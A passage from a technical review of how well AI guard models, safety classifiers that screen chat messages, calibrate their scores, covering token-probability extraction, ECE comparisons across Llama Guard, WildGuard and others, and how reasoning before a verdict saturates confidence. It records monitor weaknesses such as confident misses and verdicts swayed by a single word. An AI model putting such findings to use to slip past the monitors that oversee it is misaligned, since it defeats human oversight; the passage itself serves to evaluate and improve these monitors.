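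Serving software often returns only the most probable tokens. Xie and colleagues retrieved the top 20 and set the probability of all other tokens to zero. If "safe" falls outside the top 20, the score for "unsafe" becomes exactly 1, and all such items tie at the top of the ranking. If even one of them is actually safe, the log score would also be infinite.

The score depends on everything that precedes the verdict, including the template. Changing an instruction, reordering the policy or adding a line break before the verdict can shift both logits, so calibration measured with one template may not hold for another. When Hu swapped the letters that general-purpose models used for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error reversed in 4 of 12 tests.

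Many commercial services do not return logits. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard* that proprietary guardrails often return only their decisions, and the GPT-5.4 endpoint they used gave no token probabilities. Other services return a score, but Liu and colleagues left moderation APIs out of their tests because such scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

When a guard model's scores are unavailable, Faulkner and colleagues train a second model to estimate whether the guard model's decision is correct, given the message and the decision. In one version, they fine-tune a language model to answer "correct" or "incorrect" and rescale the probabilities of those two tokens, so the extraction method is the same but applied to the second model. They tried several such estimators on three open guard models, treating them as closed and testing on datasets the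 estimator had never seen. With the best rankings, an operator could accept between 37.5% and 52% of the decisions at an error rate of 15%. The estimates often ranked decisions usefully even where their calibration got worse on new data. An error rate of 15% is high for a filter, so this method is a fallback for operators who cannot get the logits.

### Why scores crowd at 0 and 1

When extraction works, operators often find that scores are saturated, with most so close to 0 or 1 that few lie in between for a threshold to separate. A common explanation is that training uses hard labels, which count each item as wholly safe or wholly unsafe. For an item labelled "unsafe", the training loss is −ln *p*, or ln(1 + exp(−*d*)), which is 0.127 at *d* = 2, 0.007 at *d* = 5 and 0.00005 at *d* = 10. The loss never reaches zero, so more confidence always lowers it further. According to *Attention mechanisms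 in neural networks* (2026), hard targets can therefore drive the logit of the correct label toward infinity.

A guard model trained on hard labels can still be well calibrated. Suppose it can't tell 100 training messages apart, and 70 of them are labeled "unsafe". It gives all 100 the same score, and because the log score is proper, the loss is lowest when that score is 0.70. A model large enough to recognize individual training messages can instead fit each label separately with a score near 0 or 1. It then becomes overconfident, because it gives similarly extreme scores to new messages, where it is right less often.

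That follows from arithmetic, but whether it explains the overconfidence of actual guard models is an empirical question. The most directly relevant experiments used general-purpose models, and their results conflict.

The best-controlled study suggests that hard labels are not the cause of overconfidence. Xie and colleagues trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model by three methods on the same seven tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, cut it to 0.135, and training on pairs of better and worse answers cut it to 0.117. Xie and colleagues attribute these smaller reductions to higher accuracy, since the scores stayed extreme. They argue that reinforcement learning keeps shifting probability toward whichever answer earns slightly more reward until the model is nearly certain. In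 their view, Qwen3 was already overconfident because its original training ended with reinforcement learning.

Of the tasks they tested, answering yes-or-no reading questions is the closest to a guard model's task. They sorted the original model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In nine of them, average confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 65% to almost 100%. After fine-tuning on labels, average confidence ranged from 0.61 in the lowest group to 0.99 in the highest, and was close to the accuracy in each group.

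When a model's confidence scores are saturated, changing the threshold can have little effect. In the same study, Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer fell below a set level. Raising that level from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of answers that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31% with the original model, but from 2% to 84% with the fine-tuned one. Similarly, if a guard model's scores are saturated, moving the escalation threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 may hardly change how many messages reach reviewers.

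These conditions were favorable for hard labels. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, and at the stated batch size training covered the 35,000 examples only about one and a half times, so the model had little opportunity to memorize them. Longer training could give different results. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked models over ten passes through their training data and found that the quality of their confidence scores could drop sharply from one pass to the next. The number of training examples also affected that quality considerably.

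*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It fine-tuned four models on hard labels for a multiple-choice test that Xie and colleagues also used, and the models' confidence in their wrong answers hardly fell or even rose. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even a calibrated model looks overconfident when only its wrong answers are measured.

Poor calibration may have other causes. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that calibration got significantly worse after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes poor calibration to overlap between the fine-tuning data and the model's prior knowledge. *BaseCal* (2026) lists that explanation alongside biased rewards and the loss of earlier knowledge during fine-tuning.

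Little evidence comes from guard models themselves, but one also suggests that hard labels need not cause overconfidence. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, trained ResponseGuard on 123,093 labeled examples and describes its verdicts as calibrated. ResponseGuard has no verdict token. A small added component compares the text with learned reference points for "safe" and "harmful", and the resulting difference stays between -10 and 10. That limit still allows a probability of 0.99995, so it would not prevent overconfidence by itself.

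One remedy is label smoothing, which replaces the hard targets 1 and 0 with softer ones, typically 0.95 and 0.05 when there are two labels. The loss for an "unsafe" item is then lowest at a logit difference of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, and rises beyond that. Huang and colleagues found that smoothing can preserve calibration through fine-tuning, though it helped much less in some settings.

Smoothing has general benefits, but it would leave a moderation classifier's raw scores uncalibrated. If a fraction *r* of some group of messages is unsafe, the best score under these targets is 0.05 + 0.9*r*. Messages that are almost never unsafe would all score about 0.05, which is 50 times the base rate of the service described earlier. The mapping preserves the ranking of messages, and an operator can reverse it.

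### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of guard-model calibration. They tested nine open models on twelve public datasets, using the token probability as described above to compute the ECE of each model's confidence in its verdict, with 15 bins. Six of the models can judge prompts, and all nine can judge responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. Both figures are poor, and calibration errors were larger still on prompts built with jailbreak attacks. Hu later measured a similar average ECE of 13% for four guard models, compared with 20.5% for general-purpose models.

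The averages for prompts can be misleading because two of the seven datasets behind them, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only unsafe prompts. On either one, a guard model that calls every prompt unsafe with full certainty gets an ECE of 0, which is lower than the ECE of a well-calibrated but less certain model. The middle column of the table excludes both datasets.

| Guard model | ECE on prompts, all seven sets | ECE on prompts, five mixed sets | ECE on responses, four sets |
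|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% | 22.7% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8% |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0% |

The permissive version of Aegis-Guard, NVIDIA's adaptation of Llama Guard, has the lowest error on the mixed sets, where the gap between the original Llama Guard and WildGuard nearly disappears. No model does well on either average. Results vary widely between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound similar, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set.

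Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Many of the Llama Guard family's mistakes were misses. On prompts from the WildGuard test set, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of unsafe items but flagged only 2.4% of safe ones, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% and flagged 4.4%.

In their appendix, Liu and colleagues name MD-Judge and both versions of Aegis-Guard as exceptions to this overconfidence, although all three were still miscalibrated. An operator therefore can't assume that every guard model's scores are too extreme.

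### Blank messages

Liu and colleagues also separately gave the guard models two messages that ask for nothing harmful, a single space and the word "unsafe". *UniGuard* (2026) explains that a blank message reveals which label a guard model tends to assign by default.

| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank message | Probability of "safe" for the word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |
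| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |

The defensive Aegis-Guard gives an empty message a higher probability of being unsafe than safe. Its logit difference for that message is more than 6 away from WildGuard's. The single word "unsafe" changed the verdicts of the original Llama Guard and the permissive Aegis-Guard, and left Llama Guard 3 close to even odds. These figures show that part of the score reflects the model's default and its reaction to single words. They don't measure calibration on ordinary traffic, where blank messages are unusual.

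Three versions of Llama Guard also partly judged the prompt when the template asked about the response. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a space, and asked the models to judge the response. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% after safe prompts and between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones, even though an empty response can't be harmful.

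The problem has persisted in newer guard models. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts raised the average probability of "unsafe" by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard, 0.29 for WildGuard and 0.14 for Llama Guard 4, but by only 0.01 for ShieldGemma and 0.02 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard, both of which have separate templates for prompts and responses. When an operator screens responses, a refusal of a dangerous request can therefore get a high score and be sent for review.

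### Thirteen guard models in 2026

In 2026, Lek and colleagues published a broader comparison of their own LLaDA-Guard and twelve verdict-token models. The table shows results for nine of the thirteen. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks unsafe items above safe ones, and a perfect score is 1. For the other three measures, lower is better.

| Guard model | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
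|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 13.84% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 10.91% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 8.75% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.91 | 11.81% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.91 | 12.63% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.88 | 11.90% | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 9.51% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.84 | 12.74% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
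| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.81 | 25.77% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Qwen3Guard 8B ranks items best, but its scores differ from observed frequencies by almost 14 percentage points on average. Part of that gap comes from differences between the model's policy and the datasets' labels. The comparison ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, and if a dataset's labels are more lenient than the model's policy, the scores will look too high even when the model applies that policy correctly. The model's ECE ranged from 3% on one set of responses to 27% on OpenAI's moderation set.

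Llama Guard 4 has an unremarkable Brier score of 0.127, but its log score is 1.69, worse than the 0.69 a model would get by always answering 0.5. Extreme mistakes can cause this gap because only the log score penalizes them without limit. For example, a guard model would get the same two scores if it gave the true label a probability of 1.6 in a million on 12.65% of its verdicts and was certain and right on the rest. Llama Guard 4's actual errors will be less uniform, and a log score this high also depends on the minimum probability the evaluator allows. Still, the scores suggest that the model makes many mistakes with near-total confidence.

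Granite Guardian 2B has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, but its log score is far better than Llama Guard 4's, so its errors must be much less extreme. This matters for escalation because an operator can lower the threshold enough to catch an unsafe message that scores 0.1, but not, in practice, one that scores 0.0000016.

ECE also varies between evaluations of nominally the same model and benchmark. Llama Guard 3 has an ECE of 13.9% on XSTest in Liu and colleagues' audit and 7.7% in the 2026 comparison. WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation set is 33.8% in the audit and 20.6% in the comparison. The cause is unclear, but templates, the choice of tokens, text length limits and binning could all contribute. A difference of a few points between models evaluated in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated, and an operator should measure calibration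 with the exact software it will run in production.

### Which label explains the text better?

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE, Brier score and log score of the thirteen models. It computes its score by assuming each label in turn and measuring how well it can then predict the text, whereas a verdict-token model predicts the label from the text. The message "how do I pick a lock" might be fairly predictable under either label, while a detailed threat would be easier to predict under "unsafe".

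It can do this because it is built on LLaDA, a masked diffusion model. Such models learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, whereas most language models predict each word from the ones before it. To score a message, LLaDA-Guard places the label "unsafe" next to it, hides a random 15% of its tokens and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the hidden tokens. It scales the sum up to the full length of the message and averages over three random choices of hidden tokens. Then it repeats the procedure with the label "safe" and subtracts:

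*s* = ln *p*(text | unsafe) − ln *p*(text | safe)

When the classifier judges a response, it hides tokens only in the response and keeps the prompt visible as context. A positive *s* means that the label "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe" does.

Turning *s* into a probability requires a base rate. By Bayes' rule, if a share *b* of all messages is unsafe,

*p*(unsafe | text) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s* + ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)))))

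Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. The term with *b* is then zero, and the probability is the logistic function of *s*, as it is of *d* for a verdict-token model. The assumption matches their training data, which were half unsafe, but not ordinary chat traffic. A message with *s* = 3 gets a probability of 0.95 under equal base rates. On the service with a base rate of 0.1%, the extra term is −6.9, and the same message has a 2% chance of being unsafe. This correction is needed even when average errors on benchmarks are low, because unsafe items are common in benchmarks.

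The formula alone would not guarantee good calibration even with the right base rate. LLaDA-Guard can only estimate a lower bound on each of the two log probabilities, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference. Training ties *s* to observed frequencies. LLaDA-Guard, the best-calibrated model in the comparison, also learned from hard labels. Lek and colleagues fine-tuned it on 40,000 examples, applying the usual hard-label loss to *s* and adding a second loss that rewards predicting the text well under its correct label.

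To support their argument that verdict tokens encourage shortcuts, Lek and colleagues revealed XSTest prompts to the models a tenth at a time. The scores of verdict-token models often jumped from low to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually. This is consistent with their explanation, but the models also differ in training data and architecture.

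LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%, but this is less than a percentage point below Llama Guard 3's, and LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. Without PHTest, a dataset that contains only harmless prompts, LLaDA-Guard averages 7.7%, followed by WildGuard at 8.8% and the larger Granite Guardian at 8.9%. Its advantage over most of the other models is clearer in log score, which suggests that it makes fewer confident mistakes.

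The method costs more to run because, with two labels and three sets of hidden tokens, it needs six passes through the model for each message instead of the one needed for a verdict token. The passes can run in parallel, so the delay may be less than six times as long, but a service with a million messages a day would still pay for six million passes.

In an appendix, Lek and colleagues compare the two kinds of score on the same backbone by having the trained LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict token directly. Over five datasets, average AUPRC was 0.889 for the direct verdict and 0.916 for the usual score, and average F1 was about four points lower for the direct verdict. However, the test gives the usual score an advantage, because training optimized the weights for that score and not for the verdict token.

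The appendix gives no ECE, Brier score or log score for the direct version, so the comparison is evidence about discrimination but not calibration. Some of the benefit may come from averaging alone, since the ECE on a validation set fell when the researchers used several sets of hidden tokens instead of one. A fairer test would be to fine-tune LLaDA on the verdict token with the same 40,000 examples and measure the calibration of both versions.

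## What reasoning before the verdict does to the score

Some guard models write out an argument before giving a verdict. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and GuardReasoner, an academic model trained on about 127,000 examples that include written reasoning. Software can still compute the probability of "unsafe" at the verdict token from the same two logits with the same formula. But the probability then has a different meaning, and several experiments suggest it is less useful for setting strict thresholds.

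### A score that depends on one argument

Without reasoning, the token probability is *p*(unsafe | *x*), the probability of the label given the message *x*. After reasoning, it is *p*(unsafe | *x*, *r*), where *r* is the argument the model has just written. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, make the same distinction for question answering. Before reasoning, a model's confidence should match how often it solves the question, and afterwards it should match the chance that this particular answer is right. For a perfectly consistent model, an average over all the arguments it might write connects the two probabilities:

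*p*(unsafe | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(unsafe | *x*, *r*)

In an invented group of borderline messages, 70% are unsafe. For each message, the model has a 70% chance of writing an argument that ends with "so this request is harmful" and a 30% chance of writing one that ends with the opposite conclusion. The verdict token mostly repeats the conclusion, so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.999 after the first kind of ending and 0.001 after the second. Averaged over arguments, the probability is 0.70, which is calibrated. But the operator sees only one argument per message, so the score is either 0.999 or 0.001. If the conclusions are unrelated to which messages in the group are unsafe, the expected Brier score is 0.42, twice that of a constant score of 0.70, and the expected log score is 2.9 instead of 0.61.

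Training can make this worse. Take again the 100 training messages that a guard model can't tell apart and scores at 0.70 because 70 of them are labelled "unsafe". If the training data include reasoning, each of those 70 messages comes with an argument for "unsafe", and each of the other 30 with an argument for "safe". The argument determines the label, so the training loss is lowest when the verdict token's probability is close to 0 or 1. These extreme scores are calibrated on the training data, but in use the model writes its own arguments, and some of them are wrong. GuardReasoner is trained this way. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) points out that its training examples contain reasoning that supports the correct verdict.

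If a guard model is fully saturated, meaning its confidence is 1 in every verdict, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate. Such a model has an ECE of 20% if it is right 80% of the time.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning's Razor*, researchers at Apple ran language models on the same items with and without reasoning. They prompted ordinary models to reason. For models that always reason, they switched reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section. In both modes, they supplied the opening of the answer and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. They measured recall on nine safety test sets, four of prompts and five of responses, at the threshold where at most 1% of safe items are flagged.

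Their main example is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. Reasoning raised its accuracy from about 77% to 81% but cut its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. If those rates held on the service described earlier, the model would catch 400 of the 1,000 daily unsafe messages without reasoning and 138 with it, with about 10,000 false alarms a day in both cases.

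| Model | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Recall at 1% false alarms, off | Recall at 1% false alarms, on | Recall at 1% false alarms, both scores averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
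| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

Reasoning lowered recall for all six models, although it raised accuracy for five. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had nearly the same recall with and without reasoning. Fine-tuning raised its recall without reasoning by 8 points and lowered its recall with reasoning by 16. Training on arguments for the correct label may teach a model to be certain, which would explain this result. It can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Llama model lost most of its recall when it reasoned, even without such training.

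Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on how the scores rank the items, so pushing all scores toward 0 and 1 would not change it, except where rounding creates ties. The lower recall therefore means that reasoning moved more safe items to the very top of the ranking, and no recalibration that preserves the ranking can undo that. On two of the test sets, HarmBench and XSTest, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 89% and 97% of unsafe items at a threshold of 0.5, but none at a 1% false-alarm rate. In a set with 300 safe items, recall at that rate falls to zero if just four of them score at least as high as every unsafe item.

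### How confidence climbs during the reasoning

To see where the certainty comes from, the Apple researchers cut the reasoning off after every token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message from ToxicChat, it went from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average probability across all false alarms rose steadily toward certainty in every model they traced.

The averages are weaker evidence than they look because they include only false alarms. A false alarm's final score has to be above 0.5, so some of the rise comes from that selection. Even a perfectly consistent model could go from 9% to 99% on a message, as long as this happened in no more than about 9% of its runs. The overall distribution of scores is better evidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, many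 more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the model was less confident in its mistakes.

Reasoning also corrects mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it gave its verdict without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453 false alarms. A guard model can therefore raise far fewer false alarms and still lose recall at a strict threshold, if the remaining false alarms have some of the highest scores.

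### Stricter prompts and averaged scores

One remedy in *Reasoning's Razor* is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least, say, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this instruction raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, both reasoning models. The instruction helped much less with reasoning off, but recall was still higher overall in that mode.

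The more successful remedy was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. The main demonstration is on hallucination detection, where the model checks whether the supplied documents support an answer. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the averaged score. The benefit was smaller for safety classification, where averaging restored recall to roughly its level without reasoning and accuracy stayed within about a point of the better mode, as the table shows.

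Arithmetic shows why averaging the direct score with the score after reasoning can work. If the direct score is *q* and the score after reasoning is always 0 or 1, the average is *q*/2 for items that the reasoning clears and 0.5 + *q*/2 for items that it flags. A threshold of 0.5 then reproduces the verdicts reached by reasoning, and higher thresholds separate the flagged items by their direct scores. But the average is not a calibrated probability, because an item that the reasoning flags can't score below 0.5, however weak the case against it.

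### Tests on GuardReasoner

Two studies by Na tested guard models from the GuardReasoner family. For the text version, Na trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, so the reasoning brought no measurable benefit. When the guard model wrote new arguments for the same inputs, the majority verdict differed from the original for only 5% of the inputs. Na concludes that the verdict is mostly determined before the reasoning starts. But the test did not include verdicts given without an argument, so it mainly shows that different arguments usually lead to the same verdict. If verdicts agree this often, averaging them over several runs would leave most scores near 0 or 1.

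At a 1% false-alarm rate, the reasoning guard had a recall of 10.1%, compared with 44.8% for LeanGuard, a much smaller classifier that Na trained on labels alone. The two differ in architecture and original training, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, though it is in the same direction as in Apple's results.

The other study, which introduced ResponseGuard, examined GuardReasoner-VL, a version that also handles images. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's verdict-token scores were at 0 or 1, and that the model kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. ResponseGuard, which was trained on the same examples without the reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%. Na gives no ECE for GuardReasoner-VL, but with scores this saturated, its ECE must be close to its error rate. This comparison is not a controlled test of reasoning either, because the two models have different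 backbones and training objectives.

The difference matters when an operator wants to send the least certain items to reviewers. Setting aside the half of the items with the lowest confidence cut ResponseGuard's error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. An operator could not select such a half using GuardReasoner-VL's scores, because nearly all of its verdicts have the same confidence. GuardReasoner-VL also takes about 10 seconds to write its argument and give a verdict, while ResponseGuard takes 0.07 seconds.

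Neither study tested gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is unclear how far these results apply to newer reasoning guards. Lek and colleagues found that guard models that give a verdict without reasoning first can also be poorly calibrated.

### Evidence that reasoning can help

The clearest counterexample is R1-Distill-Llama-8B in Hu's comparison of moderators. This model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason using output from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Hu took its score from the verdict after the reasoning and measured an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the original Llama model.

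Most of this improvement seems to come from accuracy, which rose from 53.6% to 81.5%. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the reasoning model's average confidence was at most 92.4%, which means its scores were not fully saturated. If both models were overconfident across the whole range, their average confidence was about 90% for the original and 92% for the reasoning model, so the reasoning model was no more cautious than the original.

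A comparison with models of similar accuracy is less favorable. The table uses AURC, the average error rate among the verdicts that remain automated as an operator sends more and more of the least confident ones to reviewers, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with reasoning | 81.5% | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.168 | 0.082 |
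| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 0.195 | 0.096 |

Of the three models, the reasoning model has the lowest ECE but is the worst at ranking its mistakes. The poor ranking fits the Apple results, which concern ranking and not ECE. This evidence is only suggestive, because Hu ran the reasoning model only once and that model differs from the others in training as well as in reasoning.

The written argument may also contain information that the verdict token's probability leaves out. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines answers to computer-security questions that were each given a 70% to 80% chance of being correct. About 75% were right, so the scores were accurate on average. But only 50% were right where the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. Correcting scores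 for such features of the reasoning, as well as topic, lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four question-answering benchmarks, and also lowered it for detecting unsafe responses in BeaverTails. The reasoning in these experiments came from the model that wrote the responses, so it remains to be tested whether a guard model's own reasoning reveals its mistakes in the same way.

Training can also make confidence after reasoning more reliable. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. They rewarded the model for matching the first number to its success rate over several attempts at a question, and the second to whether the particular answer was right. On mathematics problems, the ECE of the second number was 0.028, compared with 0.211 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. On other kinds of questions, confidence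 rose by an average of 5 points during reasoning when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. These are stated confidences on tasks unrelated to safety, but they show that reasoning need not raise confidence regardless of the evidence.

### Reading the score before the reasoning ends

Another way to avoid saturation is to read the score before the model finishes reasoning. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this for multiple-choice questions because final-answer probabilities can be "heavily saturated" after long reasoning. Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked the model for its current answer and recorded each option's probability.

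Reading the score 95% of the way through the reasoning does not always work. On a set of very hard questions, the models had often not settled on an answer by then. Gemini 3 Flash's scores at that point were far from saturated, but their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was only about 0.52, barely better than guessing. After the full reasoning, the scores were much more saturated but the AUROC was 0.58, so Kumaran used the later reading for that set.

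For guard models, cutting the reasoning at the 95% point may be too late. GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning is about 240 tokens long, so the cut would remove only the last 12 or so, and in the Apple traces the score climbed throughout the reasoning. An operator could try several earlier points on labelled messages and compare recall at the false-alarm rate the service can tolerate. The comparison should include a cut before the first word of reasoning, which gives the direct score and takes the least compute.

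## Stated confidence and repeated sampling

An operator can get a score from a guard model by asking it how sure it is, or by running it several times on the same message and counting the verdicts. Both methods need only the model's text output, so they work with commercial models that don't return token probabilities, but the scores are coarser. In the main tests on safety verdicts, token probabilities were better than either method at showing which verdicts were likely to be wrong, although the model's stated confidence was better calibrated on average.

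### Asking the model for a number

The operator gets a stated confidence by instructing the model in the prompt to give a number with its verdict. Hu used a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10, *Reasoning's Razor* used 0 to 100, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used probabilities from 0.0 to 1.0. The operator can also have the model answer "high", "medium" or "low", but this leaves only two places to set a threshold.

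Calibration also depends on whether the model states its confidence before or after its answer. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five sets of questions. The model's average ECE was 0.277 when it gave its confidence after the answer and 0.340 when it gave its confidence first.

A model generates its stated confidence as ordinary text, so that number need not match the token probability of the verdict. A guard model could output "safe" with a token probability of 0.55 and then give its confidence as 95%.

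An operator could also ask a second model to rate the guard model's verdict. When Kim and Kang had models rate supplied answers to factual questions, correct answers received only 0.056 more confidence on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 46% of the pairs the two answers received the same rating.

### From confidence in the verdict to a probability of "unsafe"

A stated confidence usually refers to the verdict, whereas a threshold needs the probability of "unsafe". If *c* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the conversion is:

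- after the verdict "unsafe", *p*(unsafe) = *c*
- after the verdict "safe", *p*(unsafe) = 1 − *c*

"Unsafe, 80%" therefore becomes 0.80, and "safe, 95%" becomes 0.05.

This works only if the model treats *c* as the probability that its verdict is right. With two labels, such a model should never state less than 50%, because the other verdict would then be the better choice. On a scale from 1 to 10, however, a model may use 1 for a pure guess, which has a 50% chance of being right. If the operator divides by ten, "unsafe, 2" becomes 0.2 and "safe, 2" becomes 0.8, so the message the model called safe gets the higher score. Mapping the scale linearly, with 1 as 0.5 and 10 as 1, would give 0.56 and 0.44, so the message called unsafe would score higher.

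Examples in the prompt can make the confidence scale more confusing. The instructions in *Reasoning's Razor* define 0 as no confidence that the classification is correct and 100 as certainty, but one sample output pairs "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15. By that definition, a score of 15 means the verdict is probably wrong. A model could instead infer from the example that low numbers mean danger. Its most certain "unsafe" verdicts would then get the lowest scores when confidence is converted to a probability that the message is unsafe. Asking for that probability directly avoids the conversion.

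### Why the numbers cluster

When stating their confidence, models tend to use only a few of the numbers on the scale, most of them high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models answer a large set of mathematics questions, sampling ten responses to each question. All three models mostly stated one of a handful of high values, even when their answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

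Small models' stated confidence can be more extreme. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model 1,000 trivia questions. Its stated confidence was near the maximum in 97.7% of cases, but only 57.2% of its answers were correct. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 for telling right answers from wrong ones, close to guessing. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state reached an AUROC of 0.805 on the same questions, so much of the information in that state about whether an answer was correct was missing from the stated confidence.

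Part of the clustering can come from the way software picks the number. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to "95", 35% to "90" and 25% to "60". If the software always takes the most probable token, the output is always 95, although the weighted average of the three numbers is 84.5. An operator who can read those probabilities could use the average as a finer score, but can usually read the probability of the verdict token as well.

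### Training a model to state better numbers

ConfTuner fine-tunes a model on the probabilities it gives to the possible confidence numbers. Suppose the levels run from 0 to *N*, the model writes level *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is the Brier penalty of each level, weighted by the chance of writing it:

loss = Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/*N*)²

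If the answer is right with probability *p*, the one-line proof for the Brier score carries over, and the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *p*) + Σ *q*ᵢ (*i*/*N* − *p*)².

The model's number does not affect the first term. The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from *p*, so it is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the level nearest to *p*. This is the central theorem of Li and colleagues, who call such a loss a proper scoring rule for verbalized confidence. With levels from 0 to 9 and *p* = 0.7, a model that always writes 6 (0.67) has an expected loss of 0.211. A model that writes 9 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest has the right average, but its expected loss is 0.42.

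Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require several steps of reasoning. Training required only one response per question and about four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four test sets the models were not trained on.

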